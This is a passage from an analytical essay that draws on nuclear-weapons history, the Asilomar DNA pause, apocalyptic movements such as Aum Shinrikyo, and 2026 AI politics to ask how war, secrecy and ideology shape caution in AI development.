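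Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Compton's enmity, in the race models' sense, was evidently below 1, even towards Hitler during a total war. He was recalling his views many years later, but the remark suggests that people can hate an enemy and still consider human extinction worse than defeat.

### Checking their own work

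In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) credits the team with taking the danger seriously but criticises how they checked it. Nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations, so they got less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The people who did review them wanted the bomb to work. Ord would have liked a second team to study the problem independently and a "red team" to make the best possible case for stopping.

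A later mistake supports this criticism. In 1954, American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 5 megatons, and it yielded 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the form they were counting on. They had spent longer on this calculation than on the ignition problem, and they knew more about fusion by then. Ord therefore doubts that the chance of a major error in 1942 was below 1 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a prediction of a bomb's exact power can fail much more easily than a prediction with an enormous margin, although nobody knew in 1942 how large the margin would be.

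The war also helped the reviewers by bringing many of the world's best nuclear physicists into the project. An outside panel in 1942 might have been independent but less competent. Outsiders could join the discussion only after the war. In March 1946, before the navy's planned underwater test, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. The same month, Bethe published his reasons for thinking the test safe and added that any improved bomb would need a new check.

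The project took less care over ordinary dangers. The army gave no warning to families living within about twenty miles of the Trinity site and evacuated none of them after the test, although its monitors found heavy fallout in places where people lived. Officials wanted to keep the bomb secret, and President Truman wanted a result while he was meeting Stalin at Potsdam. A wartime AI project might likewise check carefully whether its system could cause human extinction, while accepting the risk of accidents that would kill only some people.

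### After the German threat disappeared

Many scientists joined the project because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. The Americans did not know that Germany had already given up on building one, so they sent a mission called Alsos into Europe to investigate. By November 1944 the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

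Work on the bomb went on. Some officials had long been thinking about other targets. IEER's *Always the Target* reports that in May 1943 a committee discussed where to use the first bomb and apparently ruled out Germany. David Hawkins, Oppenheimer's assistant at the time, said the scientists didn't know about this.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the bomb project. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb, he asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. Security officers made him promise not to tell his colleagues why.

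Rotblat may have simplified the story. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the British also pushed Rotblat out. They were in a dispute with Groves over French scientists, and having a Polish citizen on their team complicated matters further. Both accounts could be true, but hardly anyone else left in either case.

Rotblat gives several reasons why the others stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. None of these reasons requires an ideology. Szilard, who had helped start the project, recalled hearing another reason from James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, who said Congress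 would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

The project kept going without the fear that had started it, and the same could happen with AI. If a nationalist movement persuaded a country to start a crash AI programme and then lost power, or if the rival dropped out of the race, the programme could still continue because thousands of people had invested money or careers in it or were curious about the work. But the United States was still fighting Japan in 1945, so this case cannot show whether the project would have continued at the same speed in peacetime.

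### Advice that arrived too late

In Chicago, where the work was further along and people had more time to think, a committee under the physicist James Franck wrote *The Franck Report* (1945). The report opposed a surprise attack on Japan, arguing that it would start an arms race in which the United States would be especially vulnerable because its people and industry were crowded into a few cities. The committee wanted to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, but according to Nuclear Museum, an aide to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, falsely told him that Stimson was away. Officials later inked out some sentences in every copy.

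The government did consider a demonstration. Four leading project scientists, Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, wrote in the Interim Committee Scientific Panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. On 21 June the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, agreed and recommended using it as soon as possible and without warning, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

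Stimson's advisers may have been right about Japan, but the Franck Report was mainly about what would happen after the war. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), it even argued that if an arms race was inevitable, keeping the bomb secret for longer would increase the American lead. The advisers were not persuaded. Total war seems to have narrowed the question to whether the bomb would bring victory sooner, and made the arms race look like a problem for later.

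On 17 July, the day after the Trinity test, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers made a final appeal in *A Petition to the President of the United States*. They asked Truman not to use the bomb before Japan knew the full surrender terms and had a chance to accept them, and to weigh the danger of an arms race. Compton passed the petition to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and the Nuclear Museum reports that Truman never saw it.

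Groves needed to know whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, so under his secrecy rules that question reached the right people. But he had no use for doubts about whether to drop the bomb, and could stop them from spreading by classifying them.

### Spies with convictions

Some scientists opposed an American monopoly on the bomb so strongly that they broke the law. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis, worked on the British project from 1941 and later at Los Alamos. He gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was about nineteen, independently described the same bomb to the Soviet Union in October 1944. Hall later said he had feared what an American monopoly might lead to.

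Neither spied mainly for money. According to Ord, Soviet recruiters found that appeals to "the good of the world" worked better, and some of their spies were disgusted when offered payment. The Soviet Union was also an American ally at the time, which made spying for it easier to justify.

Wartime haste made their work easier. In a 1946 letter that Wellerstein reproduces, Groves admitted clearing some people despite considerable doubt about their loyalty, either because he needed their knowledge or because he had no time to investigate them. A more cautious project might have excluded them but would also have lost their scientific work.

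Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Richard Rhodes favours two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium bombs in March 1943 and might otherwise not have learned about them until August 1945. The official American *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) estimated that the technical facts needed for negotiations at the United Nations might save a capable country up to a year out of five. The Soviets also needed uranium, and Kurchatov thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year.

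It is much harder to say whether the spies made the world safer. They shortened the period in which one country could threaten others with nuclear weapons without facing retaliation, but they also gave Stalin the bomb sooner. For AI, their success raises doubts about the plan discussed earlier, in which a single national project uses its lead for safety work. Ord calculates that even with security as good as Los Alamos's, key ideas might reach rivals within two months to two years, and concludes that safety research should proceed alongside the rest of the work. Communist sympathies like those of the 1940s are rarer now, but Ord suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate people to leak AI secrets.

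### The Soviet crash programme

Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority within weeks of Hiroshima. The Mayak plant in the southern Urals started its first plutonium reactor in 1948, but corrosion forced the operators to shut it down early the next year. They had workers extract tens of thousands of radioactive uranium slugs for reuse, and Kurchatov himself joined in. Discarding the fuel would have delayed the bomb.

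From 1949 to 1956 Mayak also poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers used for drinking, washing and watering cattle. This exposed about 124,000 people along the Techa and the river it flows into. One estimate put the average dose in Metlino, the nearest village, at about 1.4 sieverts. People normally get about 0.0024 sieverts a year from natural sources. The authorities eventually moved about 7,500 people away but did not tell them why.

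On 29 September 1957 a waste tank at Mayak exploded after its cooling system failed. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town that, unlike the secret city beside the plant, appeared on maps. Fallout reached an area where about 270,000 people lived. The authorities evacuated about 1,100 of them in the first ten days, but these people had already received an average dose of about half a sievert. Roughly 9,000 more left over the following year and a half.

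The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev had described it in a British magazine in 1976, but some Western experts dismissed his account. American intelligence already knew about the explosion but had said nothing in public. By comparison, fallout from Castle Bravo hit a Japanese fishing boat on 1 March 1954, and Japanese newspapers reported it about two weeks later, after the sick crew reached port. American officials had also wanted to keep the details of that test secret, but they could not control the Japanese press.

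These Soviet disasters took place in peacetime, so total war was not necessary for this kind of recklessness, though it may have contributed indirectly. The war had just killed about 27 million Soviet citizens, and it left the government with a fear of attack and a habit of sacrificing people to meet deadlines. Still, the United States also polluted rivers to make plutonium without having suffered anything comparable. The Soviet case differs mostly in how long a closed regime could leave people exposed while no one could object in public.

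### The hydrogen bomb and the DNA pause

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, came almost four years earlier than American experts had expected, according to the historian Houghton. The United States then had to decide whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

In October a committee of scientific advisers under Oppenheimer unanimously opposed a crash programme. Most members thought the United States should never build the weapon. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The civilian commission in charge of atomic energy also opposed the programme, by three votes to two.

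But military leaders and powerful members of Congress wanted the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three senior advisers for about seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and approved the programme. Four days earlier Fuchs had signed a confession in London, which made a Soviet hydrogen bomb seem even more likely.

So without a total war, opponents of a dangerous weapon got a serious hearing, but they still lost because of the same fear of a rival. Their advice was secret, and the public had little part in the decision. Opposition also became risky. In 1954 the government withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because of his position on the hydrogen bomb.

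The restraint they wanted might not have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote that Stalin would have taken an American pause as a trick or a sign of weakness. Soviet scientists had started work on the weapon before Truman's decision. A pledge that both sides could check by detecting each other's tests might have been more promising, but nobody tried to negotiate one.

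Biologists paused their own work in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that live in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off from the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for more dangerous experiments.

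Asilomar was much easier than stopping the hydrogen bomb. The pause lasted only months, few companies had money at stake, and the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended, but their government was already building the secret weapons programme described in the previous section. The biologists had therefore restrained people who were willing to talk about safety, but not the most dangerous laboratories.

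### What a few cases can show

| Decision | Total war? | Who could object | What their objections achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and using the atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Yes | Project staff, in secret | A check of the ignition risk, but no change in the bomb's use |
| Dumping waste in the Techa, 1949–56 | No | Almost nobody | Very little for years |
| Building the hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | No | Government advisers, in secret | About three months of debate |
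| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | No | Any biologist, in public | A pause and safety rules |

Only one of these decisions was made during a total war, and at least one of the others was less careful. The cases also differ in secrecy, military value, type of government and fear of a rival, so any of these differences could explain the results. Historians remember these cases because they were dramatic, which makes them a poor sample of how governments usually treat dangerous technology.

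Scientists investigated the worst danger they could imagine even during total war, and villagers on the Techa were harmed in peacetime. These cases count against the claims that total war always ends caution and that peace ensures it. The pattern fits the idea that open discussion matters more than whether a country is at war, but four cases cannot prove it. War usually brings secrecy, so a country that went to war could lose much of that openness even if its AI researchers remained as conscientious as before.

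A better test would follow the same laboratories before, during and after a war, as researchers could follow AI laboratories through a change of government. Accident records from Los Alamos and Mayak could provide some of the data, but people on secret projects may have left the most embarrassing concerns out of the files.

### An AI "Manhattan Project"

American officials now often compare AI with the atomic bomb. In May 2025 the Department of Energy called AI the next Manhattan Project. That November, Trump ordered the department to start the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science with AI, and in the order he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission is much less drastic than the state race to AGI that a congressional commission had proposed a year earlier. Rendall and colleagues quote a blunter slogan from Trump in 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

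The comparison is weak in several ways. Ord points out that governments developed the bomb as a weapon during a total war, while private companies may develop AI, which has many other uses. Over a billion people already use AI, so outsiders can find many of its faults. But they can't examine models that companies have not released, and these may be the most dangerous. There is also no equivalent of LA-602 for loss of control, because nobody has a formula for how a system more capable than its designers will behave. The physicists could compare heating with cooling because they knew how nitrogen behaves.

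Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers use the nuclear comparison selectively. They describe how Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr believed that in a democracy engineers should estimate risks and society should decide which ones to accept. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies now make both judgements themselves and use the supposed race with China to justify lower standards. Starr's approach would improve on whatever Compton did in 1942, but it was designed for accidents that engineers can count, and a limit on annual deaths helps little with a disaster that could happen only once.

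The forum post *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* argues that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have come several years later and several countries might have built it at about the same time, so a pause in AI might only let rivals catch up. This assumes that America's rivals would have worked just as fast without the Manhattan Project. But the Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme after Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, so Stalin might have waited if the Americans had.

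The American government has already tried to slow one kind of AI research on security grounds. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government that their AI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and military secrets. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported, according to Digg, that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

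This falls between Los Alamos and Asilomar. The United States was not in a total war, and the companies could decline the agency's request. But the agency wanted the work to continue in secret among a few people, whereas the biologists of 1974 announced their pause and invited others to join. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

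Secrecy can also reveal that there is something to find. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing, and guessed correctly that the Americans were working on a bomb. In December 2026, foreign codebreakers could learn of the request directly from the news.

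## Do movements that expect the end of the world seek dangerous technology?

A few movements have wanted the world to end. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, after its leader had spent years planning to start the final war he had predicted. People who want a catastrophe have no reason to be careful with powerful AI, unlike the physicists working on the atomic bomb in 1942, who wanted to be sure it would not end the world. But most people who expect the end of the world never hurt anyone, so it matters how the dangerous ones differ from the rest.

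### Waiting, withdrawing and acting

In 1419, during Bohemia's revolt against the Catholic Church, radical preachers there announced that God would destroy every town and village the following February, except for five towns where the faithful should gather. Many peasants sold what they owned and went to the five towns to wait. When February passed and nothing happened, some of the preachers began to teach that the faithful had to cleanse the earth themselves by killing sinners. These believers became known as the Taborites, and the historian Norman Cohn tells their story in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957).

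Something similar happened a century later among the Anabaptists, a radical Protestant movement. Melchior Hoffman and Jan Matthys, a baker from Haarlem, both thought the end was very close. Hoffman told his followers to wait peacefully for Christ's return. Matthys won over many of them and told them to take up the sword, and in 1534 they seized the German city of Münster.

In *Heaven on Earth* (2011), the historian Richard Landes distinguishes believers by whether they expect the new world to arrive gently or through mass destruction, and by whether they expect God to bring it about or think they must do it themselves. He considers believers most dangerous when they think that destruction is necessary and that they have to carry it out.

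People who believe that destroying the world is God's task usually wait for him to do it. Tens of thousands of Americans, known as Millerites, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, some of them went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Others withdraw, as members of the Church Universal and Triumphant did in March 1990, when they went into underground shelters in Montana to survive a nuclear war that their leader had warned of. Some members had bought guns illegally, but when no war came, the group left the shelters and attacked no one.

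In *Disaster and the Millennium* (1974), the political scientist Michael Barkun argues that people turn to apocalyptic beliefs after disasters destroy the world they knew. If so, a war or sudden mass unemployment caused by AI could bring apocalyptic movements many recruits, though it would not determine which of those movements turned violent.

### How Aum turned to weapons

Aum never came close to influencing a state, so it can show how apocalyptic belief leads a group to weapons, but not what a mass movement would do with a whole country's resources. The sect is unusually well documented. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with its former leaders, some of whom were on death row.

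Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo run by Shoko Asahara. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that nobody could avert it but that they alone would survive, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

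But Aum had started killing before that. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. The dead man's best friend tried to leave a few months later, and members killed him. Then they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. The first of these murders protected a secret and had little to do with beliefs about the end of the world. Doctrine seems to have mattered more later, when the sect moved from killing particular people to attacking whole cities. Reader (2012) explains in *Globally Aum* that the group saw all outsiders as enemies who deserved punishment, so in its view there were no innocent victims.

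Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and claimed as many as 65,000 worldwide, mostly in Russia, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Some members had scientific or medical training. The leaders spent millions of dollars on weapons, though not always sensibly. They sent members to Serbia to look for plans for an earthquake machine among the papers of the inventor Nikola Tesla, and bought land in Australia hoping to mine uranium.

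### How Aum spoiled its own work

The sect's biological weapons programme failed and, as far as anyone knows, harmed no one. Its chemical weapons killed 20 people and made thousands ill in attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995.

Much of the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme came from secrecy. The leaders did most of the work themselves, which kept it hidden but cut them off from people who knew more. Asahara could start and fund a programme overnight, but he put people in charge who were poor judges of it. At the launch of the study, Danzig explained that they also exaggerated their progress to please him (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). This is a small-scale example of the epistemic penalty, similar to the false harvest reports of the Great Leap Forward.

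Fear held Aum together. About a dozen leaders had personally committed crimes and could not leave without risking prison, and the sect isolated or killed dissidents. Nobody in the leadership seems to have objected when Aum moved on to chemical and biological weapons, according to the study's summary, reprinted in Wittes (2011), *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*. Repeated accidents did not deter them either. After the police arrested senior figures in 1995, between 80 and 90 per cent of members left, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Many ordinary members probably never knew what they were helping to make.

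Fear of the police also disrupted the work. In 1990 officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its weapons plants, which the police knew nothing about. The police were otherwise remarkably lax, and even when they had evidence that Aum was making nerve gas, no Japanese law specifically banned its production.

Police pressure may also have prompted the subway attack. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton told Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, that Aum improvised it after hearing that a raid was coming. The leaders had planned a much larger attack for that November, which they hoped would start a third world war. If Lifton is right, the threat of a raid led Aum to attack earlier and on a smaller scale, which probably saved a great many lives.

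### The groups that never tried

After 1995 American officials expected many more attacks like Aum's. Between 1998 and 2001 the United States spent billions of dollars preparing for chemical and biological terrorism. A few sceptics, such as the political scientist David Rapoport, called this a mistake and said terrorists would mostly keep to ordinary weapons. The hijackers of September 2001 used knives and passenger planes. In 2012 Reader wrote that few groups apart from Aum had ever used or tried to use chemical or biological weapons against civilians.

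Even ordinary kinds of collective violence are rare among new religious movements. In *Cults, Religion, and Violence*, Bromley and Melton list six benchmark cases from the second half of the twentieth century, including the deaths at Jonestown in 1978 and the Heaven's Gate suicides in 1997. In several of these cases, most of the dead were the group's own members, and only Aum tried to kill thousands of strangers.

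ISIS, a later case, fits the theory better. It expected a final battle at Dabiq and captured territory and laboratories, and international investigators found that it used mustard gas in Syria in 2015. But the Syrian government, a secular dictatorship, killed far more people with nerve gas in 2013. Both were fighting for survival, which may explain their use of chemical weapons better than apocalyptic belief does.

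AI could make these rare groups more dangerous even if they became no more fanatical. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 groups expect the world to end soon, one in 500 tries to build a weapon of mass destruction, and one attempt in 20 causes a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.1. If AI raised the success rate to one in two, the expected number would rise to 1.

Aum had to choose between keeping its secret and bringing in experts. A capable AI that helped such a group would ease that dilemma by providing expertise that would otherwise require recruiting an outsider. But laboratory biology takes hands-on experience, as Danzig stressed, and a chatbot can't fully supply it. A leader who punishes bad news would also still get false reports from his own people.

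### Is AI a salvation doctrine?

Some critics think an apocalyptic movement is already building AI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres call its beliefs "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping schools of thought. They include transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and longtermism, the view that our effect on the far future matters most. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, says the promise of utopia in these beliefs motivates much of the effort to build AGI. Gebru and Torres trace the ideas to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

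Torres was once a longtermist and published articles defending the view. In *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres argues that people who think they are protecting a near-infinite good can justify almost anything. The essay uses an example from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, in which the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity, and the president must decide whether to destroy Germany to stop him.

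If only people alive today count, attacking Germany is obviously unjustified. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, far fewer than Germany's population of about 84 million. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. Counting them raises the expected loss to ten billion lives, and the attack seems justified. Häggström, who broadly sympathises with longtermism, offered the example as a warning against taking such calculations literally.

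To show that this is more than a thought experiment, Torres mainly cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that AGI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. In 2023 he called for states to ban AGI by treaty and enforce the ban with military strikes if necessary, even at some risk of nuclear war. Torres also quotes the leaked minutes of a 2022 AI safety workshop in Berkeley, where someone proposed killing all AI researchers and someone else suggested mailing bombs to DeepMind and OpenAI, adding "lol". Torres admits it isn't clear how serious they were. Yudkowsky says he has never called for individual terrorism.

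Certainty that AGI would kill everyone is enough to reach Yudkowsky's conclusion, even without the promise of utopia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike would remove the danger from AGI but had a 50 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed two billion people. The expected death toll would be one billion. Someone who puts the chance that AGI kills everyone at 90 per cent would expect the strike to save 7.2 billion living people and would favour it. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent would expect the strike to save 400 million and would oppose it. Counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ possible future people would change the second person's answer, because extinction would prevent all of those lives and the war would not. So counting future people changes the answer mainly for those who think the risk is low.

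Calling this a religion doesn't show that the 90 per cent figure is wrong. The label may explain why some people accept weak arguments or how they might behave under stress, but the danger from AI depends on how AI systems work, which engineers have to examine whatever anyone believes. Gebru and Torres also make a separate argument about the systems themselves, and many of the people they criticise would agree with it. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises it as the claim that nobody can safely build a system whose uses are undefined.

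People labelled "TESCREAL" also want opposite things. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text by Yudkowsky's institute with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. The institute wants an international "off switch" for AI, while Andreessen regards regulators as the obstacle and believes more technology can solve any material problem. Churches also split over doctrine, so disagreement alone doesn't disprove the charge. But it does mean we can't use the label to predict whether someone will try to speed AI up or stop it.

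It is also hard to distinguish faith from salesmanship. Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026) repeats the charge of cult-like belief and points out that SpaceX's pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that AGI was imminent. A company would have reason to make that claim whether or not its managers believed it. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in public than in private. If Coxon is right, these people differ from both the Millerites and Aum, because they fear the end and say they are trying to avoid it, even as they build the technology that might cause it.

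A few people in AI come closer to welcoming the end. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has argued that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. He has no enemy to destroy and doesn't call for violence, but a laboratory whose leaders shared his view would have less reason to worry about losing control of AI.

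### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Opponents of regulation can also use apocalyptic language. In September and October 2025, the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the false saviour whom some Christians expect to rule before the end of the world. According to recordings obtained by newspapers, Thiel argued that a modern Antichrist would frighten people with talk of nuclear war, climate change and AI, then offer them safety under a world government. He named as examples the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, whose institute he had once helped to fund.

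One worry in this argument is reasonable. A treaty that restricted AI everywhere would need very powerful inspectors, and somebody could abuse that power. Forethought and others make similar points about concentrated power without mentioning the Antichrist. Thiel adds an enemy, which makes compromise harder. Two people who disagree about inspections can settle on fewer of them, but someone who believes they are opposing the Antichrist has reason to refuse any compromise.

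Thiel's lectures have little in common with Aum's late doctrine. He set no date, treated a world-ending war as a danger too, and wanted his listeners to hold off the end. The lectures are more likely to make compromise on AI rules harder than to inspire an attack, but this is a guess, since nobody has measured their influence.

### The attacks of 2026

On 10 April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters. Federal prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. His lawyer said he was having a mental health crisis, which could be true even if the prosecutors are right.

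A few days earlier, someone fired at the house of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. People object to data centres mostly because of electricity bills, water use and noise, so this attack may have had nothing to do with fear of extinction. Counting the two as "anti-AI violence" would hide that difference.

The man arrested in San Francisco had posted in the online chat of PauseAI, which campaigns for a treaty to halt the most powerful AI. PauseAI and other safety groups condemned the attack, and PauseAI said he had no role in the organisation. The groups had practical as well as moral reasons to condemn it, since an attack makes it easier to dismiss everyone who shares the attacker's fears. Even participants in the Berkeley workshop had noted that violence could damage their cause.

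An earlier case involved the Zizians, a tiny offshoot of the Bay Area circles that worry about AI. American authorities have linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. The dead included a landlord, the parents of one member and a border guard, but nobody who built AI. As in Aum's early years, the violence seems to have come more from the group's private conflicts than from its predictions.

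The AI industry's talk of its technology as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate, according to experts cited in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026). Oldenburg and Papyshev find that people who warn of extinction, people who want to speed AI up and some critics of present-day harms all tend to treat AI's path as already fixed. Someone who thinks that AI will kill his family and that no law can stop it may feel he has nothing to lose. But hopelessness makes many people give up, and no study has compared how often it leads to extremism with how often it leads to giving up.

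Describing opponents as murderers could be more dangerous. Coxon accused AI companies of recklessness, saying they were "gambling with our lives". *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes this accusation, but its title implies that the companies intend to kill people. A reckless company is easier to negotiate with or regulate than one that wants people dead.

### Certainty, dates, enemies and duties

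Being certain that the end is near, or setting a date for it, doesn't reliably predict which apocalyptic movements become violent, because peaceful movements do these things too. The leaders of all five movements below were sure that a great upheaval was close.

| Movement | Enemy | What believers thought they had to do | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millerites, 1844 | Nobody they had to fight | Wait for Christ | Disappointment and new churches |
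| Church Universal and Triumphant, 1990 | The Soviet Union | Survive in shelters | They came out again |
| Xhosa cattle-killing, 1856–57 | British settlers | Kill their own cattle, so that the dead would rise and drive the settlers out | About 40,000 Xhosa starved |
| Taborites, 1420 | Sinners | Wait, and later kill sinners | Massacres and war |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990s | Everyone outside the group | Start the final war | Murders and nerve gas |

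In these cases, the best predictor of harm is what believers thought they had to do, and whom they saw as the enemy largely determined who was harmed. Five well-known examples can't show how strong this pattern is. A proper test would start with a list of apocalyptic groups compiled before anyone knew which had become violent.

Certainty still matters, because people who are unsure seldom kill for a prediction. A predicted date matters most when it passes. The Taborites turned to killing after God did not act in February 1420 as they had expected, and Aum turned to starting the war it had predicted after voters rejected it. Many people have now given dates for superintelligence or human extinction. When those dates pass, most believers will probably be relieved, but a few may decide that they have to act themselves.

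Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, had almost nothing in common with someone who puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 20 per cent, thinks AI developers are mistaken rather than evil, and writes to a senator about it. But Asahara also began by saying that his followers could avert the apocalypse, and he alone decided what they had to do next. A safety movement whose members openly challenge its leaders' forecasts has some protection against one person gaining that kind of control.

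A state that believed it had to fight the final war would be far more dangerous than any sect, because it would avoid the two problems that hampered Aum most. It could recruit experts openly and would have no police to fear.

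## Is ideology already shaping AI development?

Ideological capture can begin well short of preparing for a final war, which neither the American nor the Chinese government is doing. Soviet genetics under Lysenko had three signs of capture that we can also look for in AI: people chosen for loyalty over competence, findings suppressed, and doctrine repeated as fact. In AI, the third sign would mean systems made to repeat doctrine.

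Ordinary politics can look like ideological capture. New governments appoint people who agree with them, customers set conditions, and companies that train chatbots have to decide how they should answer questions about abortion. These practices become capture when loyalty or doctrine overrules evidence about what works or what is safe. A rule that binds only the government's opponents, or that nobody can challenge without losing their livelihood, is also a bad sign.

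### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. Google's Gemini had produced such pictures in 2024, and Google apologised and suspended the feature. The company had put a social aim ahead of historical accuracy, which is a mild case of a system made to repeat doctrine.

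When Trump signed the order, he was less neutral than its text, saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). But the order requires fairly little of companies, which may even build political judgements into a model if users can easily find out about them. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to ask sellers for a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, guides for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for results of political bias tests, or for details of changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The guidance doesn't cover private sales, and it only encourages agencies to apply it to national security systems. It expires in December 2027 unless the government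 extends it.

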